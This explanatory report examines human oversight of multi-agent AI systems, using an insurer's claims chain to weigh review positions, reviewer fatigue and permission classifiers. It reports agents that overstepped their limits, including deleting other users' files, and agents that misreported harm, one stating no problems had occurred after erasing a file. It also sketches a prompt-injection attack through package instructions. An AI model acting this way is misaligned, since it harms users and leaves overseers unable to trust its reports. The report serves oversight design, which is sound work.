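Suppose an agent can work alone for 45 minutes and then needs five minutes of a supervisor's time. The formula gives 45 / 5 + 1 = 10. Each agent occupies the supervisor for five minutes of every 50-minute cycle, so ten agents fill her time exactly. The 1 stands for the agent she is dealing with while the other nine run.

A supervisor with ten agents is busy all the time, which is itself a problem. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying within that limit would reduce the number of agents from ten to seven. The insurer's reviewers, who spend five hours of a seven-hour day checking, are already at about this limit.

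Researchers can also measure fan-out directly by adding robots until the team stops doing better. Olsen and Wood did this in *Fan-out*, using simulated robots on a search task. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), their results levelled off at about eight robots per person. The 2014 paper's own experiments with large swarms of simple robots suggested that some tasks have no such plateau.

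### Time lost to waiting

The formula assumes that the supervisor turns to each agent the moment it needs her. In practice an agent may have to wait because she is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the denominator:

agents per person = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With ten minutes of waiting, the supervisor in the example can manage 45 / (5 + 10) + 1 = 4 agents instead of ten.

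Cummings and Mitchell count an agent's waiting time as if it used up the supervisor's time, even though she could be helping another agent meanwhile. They do this because a waiting agent has already fallen below the acceptable level, and someone should be dealing with it. They offer the result as an upper limit on how many machines a person can handle, not as a forecast of how many she will handle well.

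A supervisor who hasn't noticed a problem has lost situation awareness. The usual definition, from the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is going on, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. A claims manager might see that refusals are up without understanding that they all involve hidden pipes. Or she might understand this but fail to foresee that the file of settled claims will make tomorrow's refusals worse. Supervisors can lose awareness when they have too much to do, or so little that they get bored.

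Cummings and Mitchell measured the effect with 12 participants, who each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. The participants had to reroute drones around new threats, keep them on schedule and answer questions from a commander. They worked in four groups of three. The first group used a text table, and the second used a graphical timeline with the same information. For the third, the software added advice on how to avoid busy periods ahead. For the fourth, it armed and fired the weapons itself unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Everyone did an easier and a harder half-hour session.

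Waiting caused by lost awareness averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waiting in a queue and 82 seconds for the interaction itself. The researchers counted a participant as unaware when a drone had a problem and the participant was doing nothing. These lapses accounted for 63% of the delay in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. When the researchers included delays in the formula, the predicted number of drones per person fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the software version.

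The 36% reduction was for the version with the veto, which puts a person on the loop, like the insurer's queue of refusal letters. This arrangement spares the officer routine work but does not ensure that she notices a letter she should stop. In the version with scheduling advice, users became so absorbed in smoothing out future busy periods that they lost track of the drones they were supervising at the time.

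The experiment had only three people on each version, too few to show reliably which design is best, and the differences between versions in time lost to unawareness were not statistically significant overall. It is safer to conclude that unnoticed problems waste more time than queues do. An insurer that wants each reviewer to cover more claims should therefore first look for ways to alert her to the claims that need her attention.

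### What fails with language-model agents

Olsen and Goodrich illustrate neglect time with a simple robot that travels in the direction the user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, and then stops. Anyone watching can see that it needs help. A language-model agent that misreads a plumber's report still returns its answer as quickly and fluently as when it is right, so the supervisor can't tell when its neglect time ran out.

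Robots can have a milder version of this fault. A robot may look effective because it is closing in on its target at full speed, when it is actually making negative progress by heading into a dead end. Users in Olsen and Goodrich's experiments frequently spotted the dead end before the robot did. The claims manager sees one line per claim, so she has no comparable view of where her agents are going.

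Interaction time also usually rises when an agent works alone for longer, because there is more to check. Correcting a robot's heading, by contrast, takes about as long after an hour as after ten minutes. If neglect time doubles to 90 minutes and the review takes ten minutes instead of five, the formula still gives ten agents per person. Mitchell and colleagues say a thorough reviewer would have to follow the agent's written reasoning, choice of tools, changing plans and exchanges with other components, all produced faster than the reviewer can read them.

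The formula also assumes that the machines are identical and work independently, but the insurer's agents depend on each other and can share mistakes. As a result, 400 claims could need attention on the afternoon after a storm. The waiting time that day would be many times longer than usual, which an average neglect time would not predict.

The number of agents per supervisor is the wrong measure of workload for a claims chain, because four agents with one supervisor make 2,000 decisions a day. The insurer should instead multiply the number of decisions that need a person by the minutes each one takes, then compare the total with the 15 hours of review time it has.

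### Two models of a limited reviewer

Two independent researchers published mathematical models in 2026 that deal with decisions instead of machines. Neither model's predictions come from tests on human reviewers.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) considers a guard, a program that assigns a risk score from 0 to 100 to each action a coding agent proposes. The guard lets low-scoring actions through and sends the rest to a person. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand, most chosen to be difficult, and judged that 83 needed a person's approval or should be blocked. If a missed catastrophe counts as 50 times as bad as a false alarm and the reviewer never tires, the best policy is to send her almost every action.

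Turan then simulated a reviewer who does tire. She makes no mistakes until she reaches her capacity. After that, her reliability falls by two percentage points with every review until it reaches 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would be 50% reliable by her fiftieth review and 20% reliable by her sixty-fifth.

| Reviews before she tires | Safest share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she sees everything |
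|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer was worse in all three cases, because reviewing harmless actions used up attention that the dangerous ones needed later. Turan states that this result follows from the assumed fatigue. A reviewer who recovered after a break would do better than the simulated one, but a real reviewer would also make mistakes when fresh. The percentages also don't carry over to the insurer, because two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, while most of the insurer's claims are routine. Even so, anyone who wants to escalate more cases has to show that the extra reviews catch more errors than they cause the reviewer to miss elsewhere.

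It is also unclear which actions a guard should escalate. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and their ratings agreed only moderately. The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 of 125 actions safe, while the cautious one rated 45 safe.

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, asks how much review a company needs to reach a given standard. The formula is

minimum share to review = (target − agent's success rate) / (agent's error rate × catch rate)

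In Azevedo's example, an agent is right 55% of the time, the company's target is 80%, and the reviewer catches 65% of the errors in the work she reviews. If she reviewed everything, she would correct 65% of the 45% that is wrong, or about 29 percentage points. Getting from 55% to 80% takes 25 points, so she must review 25/29.25 of the work, or about 85%. Reviewing everything would raise quality only to about 84%, so a company that wanted 90% would need a better agent or a better reviewer.

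This formula keeps the reviewer's catch rate constant regardless of workload, an assumption that looks fragile in Turan's model. If the strain of reviewing 85% of the work lowered the reviewer's catch rate from 65% to 55%, reviewing everything would add slightly less than 25 points, and the 80% target would also be out of reach.

Azevedo also describes an effect called masking. If an agent is right two-thirds of the time, and a reviewer checks all its work and catches 70% of its errors, the finished work is 90% correct. Someone who judges the agent by the finished work will think it is right 90% of the time instead of 67%, an overestimate of 35%. A manager who removed the reviewer because of the 90% figure would then get work that is one-third wrong. Bainbridge noticed something similar in process plants, where automatic controls compensated for a developing fault and so hid the trend until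 it was beyond control. The insurer can avoid masking by recording the agents' decisions before anyone corrects them, and by using only that record when it considers giving the agents more freedom.

### How the insurer could spend its 15 hours

By the time claims reach the payment agent, about 91.3% of the decisions are right and 175 a day are wrong. Suppose the insurer wants 95% to be right, and its reviewers catch 70% of errors when they spend six minutes on each claim. By Azevedo's formula, they would have to review 61% of claims, or about 1,220 a day. That would take 25 reviewers a total of 122 hours a day, but the insurer has only three reviewers.

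If the three reviewers pick their 150 claims at random, about 13 of those will be wrong and they will catch nine. If they instead spent 27 seconds on each of the 2,000 claims, they would match this by catching just 5% of the errors. Judged only by the number of errors caught, the faster review could be the better use of their time.

But in 27 seconds a reviewer can do little more than compare the decision with the assessment agent's finding. That comparison reveals at most 56 of the 175 errors, and an ordinary program could make it on every claim. To find any of the others, the reviewer has to open the plumber's report and the photographs. She needs the six minutes for this work, which a simple program can't do.

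Some errors also do more harm than others. Reviewing all 100 high-stakes claims properly takes ten hours and, at a catch rate of 70%, would stop six of the nine wrong decisions among them. A glance at each claim would stop three at most. The remaining five hours are enough to review 50 more claims.

Each reviewer would then handle about 50 claims a day, 33 of them high-stakes. The insurer doesn't know when its reviewers begin to tire, so until it measures this, it should give them the high-stakes claims first.

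## Choosing where in the chain people sit

The insurer's reviewers could spend some of their 15 hours writing rules for the agents, agreeing on an approach to an unusual batch of claims, or watching the outgoing letters and stopping suspicious ones, instead of spending all of them checking finished decisions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews in which developers described four forms of oversight: setting controls beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it in real time and reviewing its work afterwards. Many developers also approve or refuse single actions while the agent works, which is a fifth position.

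| Position | What the person sees | What she can change | What she misses | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting rules before the run | Past cases, but no current one | Every later decision | Cases nobody foresaw | Many similar decisions that come too fast to review |
| Approving a plan | The proposed steps and their purpose | The whole approach, before work starts | Departures from the plan, and facts that emerge later | Long or unusual tasks |
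| Approving single actions | One action, often without its history | That action | Patterns, and errors in the information behind the action | A few grave or irreversible actions |
| Monitoring with power to interrupt | Actions, queues and totals as they happen | Anything that hasn't taken effect yet | Errors that look routine | Work slow enough for someone to stop it |
| Reviewing afterwards | The outcome, the records and any complaint | Reversible outcomes and future rules | The chance to prevent the harm | Reversible decisions, and patterns across many cases |

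Most of the evidence about these positions comes from programmers. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' tool use through Anthropic's public interface. A programmer who approves a command could often have typed it herself, but a claims officer has to judge a decision based on documents she may not have read. The figures below are therefore only a rough guide to what would happen at the insurer.

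### Setting rules before the run

A person who writes rules in advance influences every claim without seeing any of them. Baum and colleagues call a developed form of this "anticipatory oversight". Before the agents start, the principal writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content. The claims manager's agenda might include these entries:

- Purposes: pay valid claims quickly, but put accuracy first when the two conflict.
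- Limits of authority: the agents may settle claims of up to 20,000 euros, but may not refuse a claim from a family that can't live at home.
- Considerations for cases the rules don't settle: the exclusion for gradual damage exists because some customers ignore leaks they can see.
- Escalation conditions: hand the claim to an officer if the pipe was hidden, if the documents disagree about the cause, or if refusals for one kind of damage double within a day.

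The agents work within the agenda, and afterwards the principal inspects what they did and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues describe this cycle as a spiral, because each round should leave the agenda more detailed and better tested. Inspection can uncover a commitment that nobody wrote down. The manager may not realise that she wants someone to phone elderly customers before refusing their claims until she has read a month of refusals that went out without a call. Inspection can also reveal conflicts between considerations that the agenda didn't rank, or decisions that a customer could reasonably dispute. The manager could inspect escalated claims every day, but she would need weeks of claims to see patterns.

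The document has no effect unless something makes the agents follow it. Baum and colleagues name three kinds of mechanism: training that makes an agent responsive to the agenda's reasons, limits inside its decision process, and outside restrictions such as sandboxes and alarms. The escalation condition for hidden pipes could easily fail because the intake agent leaves the pipe's location out of its summary, so the manager would also have to require that agent to record the location.

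One objection is that this paperwork creates an illusion of control. The insurer could hold a monthly inspection meeting, file the minutes and go on refusing the same claims. Baum and colleagues accept that their approach cannot rule this out, but reply that it makes a pretence easier to identify. Unlike a compliance checklist, a real agenda sets out reasons and how they interact. A real inspection compares patterns of behaviour with those reasons instead of just adding to the records. The principal also owes an explanation for harm within her role, whether or not she completed the formalities.

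This reply works only if someone looks for the signs. An insurer that neglects its inspections is unlikely to investigate that neglect, so an outsider should ask to see a rule that changed after an inspection and a claim that was decided differently as a result. Baum and colleagues also limit their account to one person supervising one or more agents, and they exclude institutions as principals. The insurer can therefore use their method but can't assume that their argument about responsibility covers a company.

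People may also avoid making decisions in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions involving email, travel and spending. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action individually. A second group decided only the ten actions that a model referred to them, which included all seven excessive ones. A third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

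The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided every action and 54% in the group with the model. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked the two excessive actions in that category without blocking anything the user needed, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. The rule-writers felt as much in control as people in the other groups.

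Nothing real was at stake in Yan's simulation, and the four categories were broad. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that decided every action remained reliable. The experiment doesn't establish why the rule-writers approved more. It does show that a rule requiring the agents to ask someone only postpones the decision and uses review time. The reviewers can examine 150 claims a day, so the claims manager should estimate how many an escalation condition will send them before she adds it.

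### Approving a plan

A plan shows a supervisor what the agent intends to do while she can still change the whole approach. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to take a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The gap suggests that people think harder about plans, but it doesn't prove that they find more errors. Most single actions are probably harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. A user may also reject a sound plan because she prefers a different approach.

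A better argument for reviewing plans is that developers commonly step in because an agent has misunderstood the task, and a supervisor can often spot a misunderstanding in the plan, before the agent has acted on it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of these, 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked. Fewer (34%) had intervened because it was about to run a risky command.

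The insurer handles 2,000 similar claims a day, so the manager would learn little from a plan for each one. A plan would be more useful after a storm, when 400 claims of one kind arrive in a day. The orchestrator could propose grouping them by postcode, using weather records to confirm the cause, and applying the exclusion for gradual damage where a roof was already in poor condition. The manager might notice that the plan doesn't include looking at the photographs. In a few minutes, she could correct a mistake that would otherwise affect hundreds of customers.

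Plan approval wouldn't have helped the customer with the leak under her kitchen floor. The plan for her claim would have been something like "summarize the documents and compare them with the policy", which is reasonable. The error arose when an agent changed the plumber's words while carrying out that plan. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had approved an action expecting one thing, but the agent did another. Anyone who relies on plan approval therefore also needs a rule that makes the agents stop when their work departs from the plan.

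### Approving single actions

Someone who approves individual actions can stop each one. Before changing the default in Claude Code in August 2026, Anthropic tested how often people stop them. The new default, auto mode, replaces most approval requests with a classifier that blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. When an action is blocked, Claude usually looks for another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

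For the trial, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

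The testers would have added little as a second check. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The real gain could be even smaller, because people may look less closely at a command they know software has already passed.

The setting was artificial. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a bad command couldn't harm them, so people protecting their own files might do better. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, the kind that a classifier for destructive commands should recognise. Anthropic sells the product it tested, and published the results in its announcement of the new default. It didn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the trial, so readers can't weigh the 89% against the harm from false alarms.

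Anthropic's data from real use point in the same direction as the trial. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and the people who used auto mode may have differed from the others in experience or in the kind of work they did, so the comparison couldn't establish the effect alone.

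Independent surveys also suggest that people approve actions too easily outside the laboratory. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after adjustment for how much they used agents.

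Salerno and colleagues found a similar mix of habits in a survey that followed 18 interviews. Of the 107 practitioners who answered its questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. About three-quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee explained the shortcuts by saying that otherwise "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Both surveys relied on volunteers' own accounts, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general and may overstate how carefully people check requests.

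At the insurer, an officer who approves refusals one at a time would have seen "refused, gradual damage" and a button. Her position would have been much like the testers', except that a wrong refusal looks less alarming than a command to delete files. Approving decisions one at a time makes more sense for a small number of serious decisions, where she has time to open the file.

### How the classifier does in other tests

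If people are this poor at routine approvals, the obvious alternative is to have software make them. Outside tests of Anthropic's classifier were less favourable than the trial. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and wants more independent confirmation that it is safe. His main worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. For example, the instructions for a software package could tell the agent to run a second, malicious package before testing the first. Willison doesn't see how a classifier could catch this, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

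Anthropic had paid for two outside tests. Apollo Research, a British safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic used some of them to improve it. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against recent Claude models without the classifier, so the test is much stronger evidence about the models than about the classifier.

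The most useful independent test covered actions that were ordinary in themselves but went beyond what the user wanted. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents with automatic checkers tasks such as clearing out old files, where an agent might propose to delete a colleague's files as well as the user's own. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-bounds actions (54%), Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%) and Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%). The checkers also blocked between 10% and 37% of the actions that were within bounds.

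When Yang and colleagues looked for the cause, they found that in 132 of the 143 cases the action broke a limit that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. The checker could not have known that the agent was allowed to act only on the user's own files. Stronger models didn't solve this. Codex's checker approved 82 of the 84 actions when it ran on one. Claude Code's checker approved one of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the more careful second stage of the check, and the product treats a refusal as a block.

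Stating the limits worked much better. When Yang and colleagues added sentences that did so, such as one allowing the agent to delete only the user's own files in a given project, the three checkers approved 8–26% of the actions that broke the limits, compared with 67–92% when the limits were unstated. They also blocked fewer legitimate actions. In 384 new runs with these sentences, the agents proposed no actions outside the limits. These results are a best case, because the researchers took the sentences from the answer key they used for grading, and a real user would forget some of her limits.

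The two sets of results are consistent, since Anthropic's classifier did well on commands anyone could recognise as dangerous, whereas the checkers in Yang and colleagues' test did badly when the danger depended on a rule nobody had written down. Wrongly refusing an insurance claim is closer to the second kind of case. An automatic check on the insurer's letters would need the manager's rules about hidden pipes and uninhabitable homes, so her work before the run also determines how well software can check single actions during it.

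### Monitoring with the power to interrupt

A person who monitors agents is on the loop. In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions with its agents. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for new users.

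Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. Beginners approve each action, so they have little reason to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and intervene when it goes wrong. This is plausible, but the people who went on to complete 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start. Nor does every interruption mean that someone caught an error. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but people also stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because they had enough help to continue alone (7%). The data don't show how many harmful steps went ahead without intervention.

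The habits of experienced users may also be a poor guide to what beginners will do. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Beginners can therefore let the agent run from the first day, with a classifier in the background, before they have had the hundreds of sessions in which others learned when to interrupt.

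An agent can also stop to ask a question. On complex tasks, Claude Code did this more often than people stopped it, usually to offer a choice between approaches or to gather test results. This helps when the agent recognises that it is uncertain. The insurer's first sub-agent gave no sign of doubt when it turned "had probably been dripping" into "long-standing leak", so it would have had no reason to ask.

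Monitoring is harder in a chain than with one agent. A developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said of sub-agents' work and instructions that "you can't really perceive that". At the insurer, an officer could watch the queue where refusal letters wait for an hour before they are sent. She would be unlikely to pick out one mistaken refusal, because rare errors are hard to spot, but she could notice that refusals for gradual damage had doubled since the morning and hold all of them. To do this, she needs a count of refusals by reason, and the hour's wait has to come while stopping a letter still makes a difference.

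Yan suggests a version of this for consumer agents. A reversible action would go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancelled it, and the user could undo it afterwards. The insurer's hour-long queue uses the same idea with a longer delay. Neither works for an action that takes effect immediately.

### Reviewing afterwards

A person who reviews finished work has the best evidence. She can read the whole file at her own pace, compare it with other cases and consider any complaint from the customer. She can reverse an ordinary refusal and change the rule that caused it, but for the 100 high-stakes claims her review may come too late.

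Developers rely heavily on this position. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 74% manually reviewed an agent's changes. But 69% of respondents in Wu and colleagues' survey agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that agents write, and about half found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Only 20% logged or audited the agent's actions. Logs and audits matter because some harm leaves no trace in the finished product. For example, an agent can read a password file, send it elsewhere and still deliver perfect code.

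An insurer's refusal letter can be polite and cite the right clause but still rest on a false summary. A reviewer who reads only the letters will approve many wrong ones, so she also needs the original documents and a record of what each agent passed on. She should also choose some cases at random. If she reviews only complaints, she will miss customers who accepted a wrong refusal because they didn't know they could challenge it, and customers the chain overpaid.

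### Placing the insurer's 15 hours

Reviewers' time spent at one of these positions isn't available for the others. Suppose the insurer puts a gate after the payment agent has prepared each payment or letter but before anything goes out. Reviewers there can also see the payment agent's mistakes, which bring the total to about 230 wrong claims out of the day's 2,000, including 11 or 12 of the 100 high-stakes ones. The three reviewers could spend 27 seconds on every claim, or six minutes on each of 150 claims, made up of the 100 high-stakes claims and 50 others chosen at random.

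Assume that a hurried reviewer catches 13.6% of errors, like the testers in Anthropic's trial, and that a careful one catches 70%.

| Errors caught in a day | Hurried review of all 2,000 claims | Careful review of 150 claims |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 1.6 | 8 |
| Other | 29.7 | 4 |
| Total | about 31 | about 12 |

Hurried review catches more than twice as many errors as careful review, but fewer than two a day are high-stakes. If an ordinary error does 1 unit of harm and a high-stakes error does *h* units, hurried review prevents 29.7 + 1.6*h* units of harm a day and careful review prevents 4 + 8*h*. These amounts are equal when *h* is about 4, so the insurer should choose careful review if a high-stakes error does more than about four times the harm of an ordinary one.

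It very probably does. A customer who waits an extra month for a repair bill is inconvenienced, while a family that can't go home may have to pay a month's rent elsewhere. The result doesn't depend on how often the agents are wrong, provided high-stakes claims are no more error-prone than others, because a higher error rate raises both sides of the comparison equally.

The result depends on the two catch rates. If careful review caught only 50% of errors, a high-stakes error would have to do more than six times the harm. If hurried review caught only 5%, as the testers did after 50 requests, it would stop 11 or 12 errors a day in total, no more than careful review does. The lower figure may be closer to the truth, since each reviewer would face almost 670 claims a day. But neither figure comes from insurance work, so the insurer should measure its own reviewers before relying on the calculation.

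Only the 100 high-stakes claims need a person's review before their letters go out. The insurer can correct ordinary mistakes later, so it could send the letters for the 50 random claims at once and review those claims the next day. Customers would get faster answers, and the reviewers would still learn how often the chain goes wrong on ordinary claims.

### Whether a person must approve every irreversible step

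The simplest rule would require a person's approval before an agent takes any irreversible step. Its supporters can argue that approval is the last chance to prevent harm that later review cannot repair. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Despite its trial, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

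Opponents reply that people can give compulsory approval without exercising any judgment. According to The Decoder, Anthropic argues that requiring manual approval for every action creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that need fewer interruptions, but its claim is consistent with the independent surveys. Baum and colleagues add that continuous review of single actions defeats the purpose of delegating work to an agent. Neither argument rules out human approval for a few grave actions, and Baum and colleagues want the agenda to specify when a person must step in.

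Much of the disagreement is about how many steps count as irreversible. Each of the insurer's 2,000 claims ends with a letter, which can't be unsent, so if the rule is read literally it applies to all of them, and the reviewers would again have only 27 seconds per claim. If the rule covers only steps whose effects the insurer can't undo at acceptable cost, it applies to about 100 claims, and the reviewers have the ten hours needed to review those properly.

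Many governments and agent developers prefer a risk-based approach, which requires human decisions at defined points, typically when an action is high-stakes, irreversible or sensitive, when an agent behaves unusually, or when it reaches a limit the user has set. At other points, people can monitor the agents, review their actions in batches or use AI reviewers, although AI reviewers may share the agents' blind spots. The people in charge can relax the approval requirements as agents prove reliable.

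This approach uses people's time better, but it depends on correct sorting. If the intake agent fails to record that a family can't live at home, the claim never reaches the reviewer. An agent that misses 3% of such cases would let three high-stakes claims a day skip review. The insurer could reduce the risk by asking customers on the claim form whether they can live at home, and using a rule that no agent can change to send every "no" to a reviewer. Relaxing approvals also needs care, because a good record may reflect the reviewers' corrections as much as the agents' reliability.

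The two sides could agree to limit the chain's irreversible steps each day to the number that reviewers have time to check carefully. Suppose a storm doubles the insurer's high-stakes claims to 200. Careful review would take 20 hours, and the reviewers have 15. The insurer could hold some letters until the next day, bring in more staff or return some claims to human handlers. It shouldn't shorten each review to fit, because reviewers would still give approvals but catch far fewer errors.

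For the most serious steps, the insurer could also bar its agents from taking the action. Claude Code's classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Some developers set similar limits. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 56% said they would never give an agent full administrative access, and one interviewee preferred to carry out justified deletions himself. At the insurer, the agents could assemble the file for a high-stakes refusal and leave the decision and the letter to an officer. To write the letter, she would have to find reasons in the file, whereas she could approve a finished one after reading a single line.

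## Giving the supervisor the evidence to judge and the power to stop

An officer who writes a refusal herself will look for reasons in the file. If the file holds only the agents' findings, she can write a confident letter about a long-standing leak without learning that the plumber wrote "probably". She needs to see the evidence behind the findings and have a way to act on any doubts. Sterz and colleagues call these two needs epistemic access and causal power, and the insurer has to build both into the chain.

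### Why the chain's own summary is not enough

Evidence helps a reviewer only if it would look different when the decision is wrong. At the insurer's gate, about 230 of the day's 2,000 decisions (11.5%) are wrong. Suppose the reviewer reads "refused, gradual damage, long-standing leak". The agents write that line both when a customer ignored a visible leak and when the agents misread a report about a hidden one, so after reading it, the reviewer should still put the chance of an error at about 11.5%.

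Now suppose she opens the plumber's report. Assume that such reports conflict with the decision in 80% of wrong cases and, because plumbers sometimes write carelessly, in 5% of right ones. If this report conflicts with the decision, the chance that the decision is wrong is

(0.115 × 0.80) / (0.115 × 0.80 + 0.885 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68

If there is no conflict, the same calculation gives less than 3%. She learns more from one original document than from any number of the agents' summaries.

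Zhu and Cai similarly call an agent's work verifiable only if people can check whether it succeeded, whether it complied with policy and what important side effects it had, using evidence "outside the model's own narrative". Asking the decision agent whether it is sure would not meet this standard.

Coding agents show how unreliable that narrative can be. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, or of flaws that would let them. ("YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for letting an agent act without approval.) In the cases of actual or demonstrated harm where the reports made the agent's reaction clear, 68% of the agents carried on as if nothing had happened, 21% admitted the harm and 11% gave a false account of it. Right after erasing a file, one agent reported that no problems had occurred.

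People tend to post about disasters, so these figures don't measure how often agents cause harm. But they suggest that a supervisor who relied on the agent's own report would have learned of the harm in only about a fifth of these cases.

### Effects instead of commands

Original documents help a reviewer judge something that has already happened, such as how a pipe came to leak. To approve an action, she also needs to know what it will do. Zhong and colleagues found that approval prompts usually show a command and not its effects. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. In another of their examples, an agent builds a program that relies on a software package an attacker has tampered with. The user sees only an ordinary build command, but the build also reads the user's private login key.

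Programs that screen commands for danger have the same weakness. A file can be deleted in many ways, so blocking the usual command leaves the others open, and an approved command can do different things depending on its settings. Zhong and colleagues counted 52 reports in which a filter failed because it checked the command rather than its effect.

Uninformative prompts contributed to the incidents in 31 of the 290 reports, while in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking. Better prompts alone would therefore have prevented only a small part of the harm. Zhong and colleagues argue that the two problems are connected, because people who receive many prompts they can't interpret give up and allow everything. This is plausible, but incident reports can't prove it.

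YoloFS is a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area. The agent works as if the changes had taken effect, but the original files don't change until the user accepts the result. The agent cannot accept its own changes. The user sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed. The agent also sees the effects of each command and can go back to an earlier state.

The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the task, so it stayed in the staging area for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and interrupted the user less. Zhong and colleagues designed both the system and the tests, and 11 tasks is a small sample. A user who skims the final list could still accept the three bad results.

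The insurer could apply the same idea to letters and payments by letting the payment agent prepare them but not release them. For the leak under the kitchen floor, the reviewer's screen would then show the consequences instead of "close claim, gradual damage": the customer gets none of the 6,000 euros she claimed, the letter goes out at three o'clock, and the decision enters the file of settled claims. The screen could also show the effect of the whole batch, such as 130 refusals for gradual damage, up from 60 the day before.

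### A record of every step

A reviewer who doubts the phrase "long-standing leak" has to find out where it came from. For this she needs an execution record, a log of what each agent received, did and passed on. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works related to such records. A full record includes the agents' instructions, the documents they retrieved, the tools they used and the results, what they read from and wrote to memory, their messages to each other and their final output. It also links these items, so the reviewer can follow the phrase from the letter back to the intake agent's summary and then to the plumber's own sentence.

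The survey distinguishes between information that influences a decision and information that supports it. For instance, a mistaken refusal in the file of settled claims might cause the decision agent to refuse a similar claim, but it does not justify that refusal. Software can log much of this influence as the agents work, but deciding whether the plumber's report supports the words "long-standing" takes judgment. A screen that only links the letter to the report could mislead a reviewer into assuming that the report supports the refusal.

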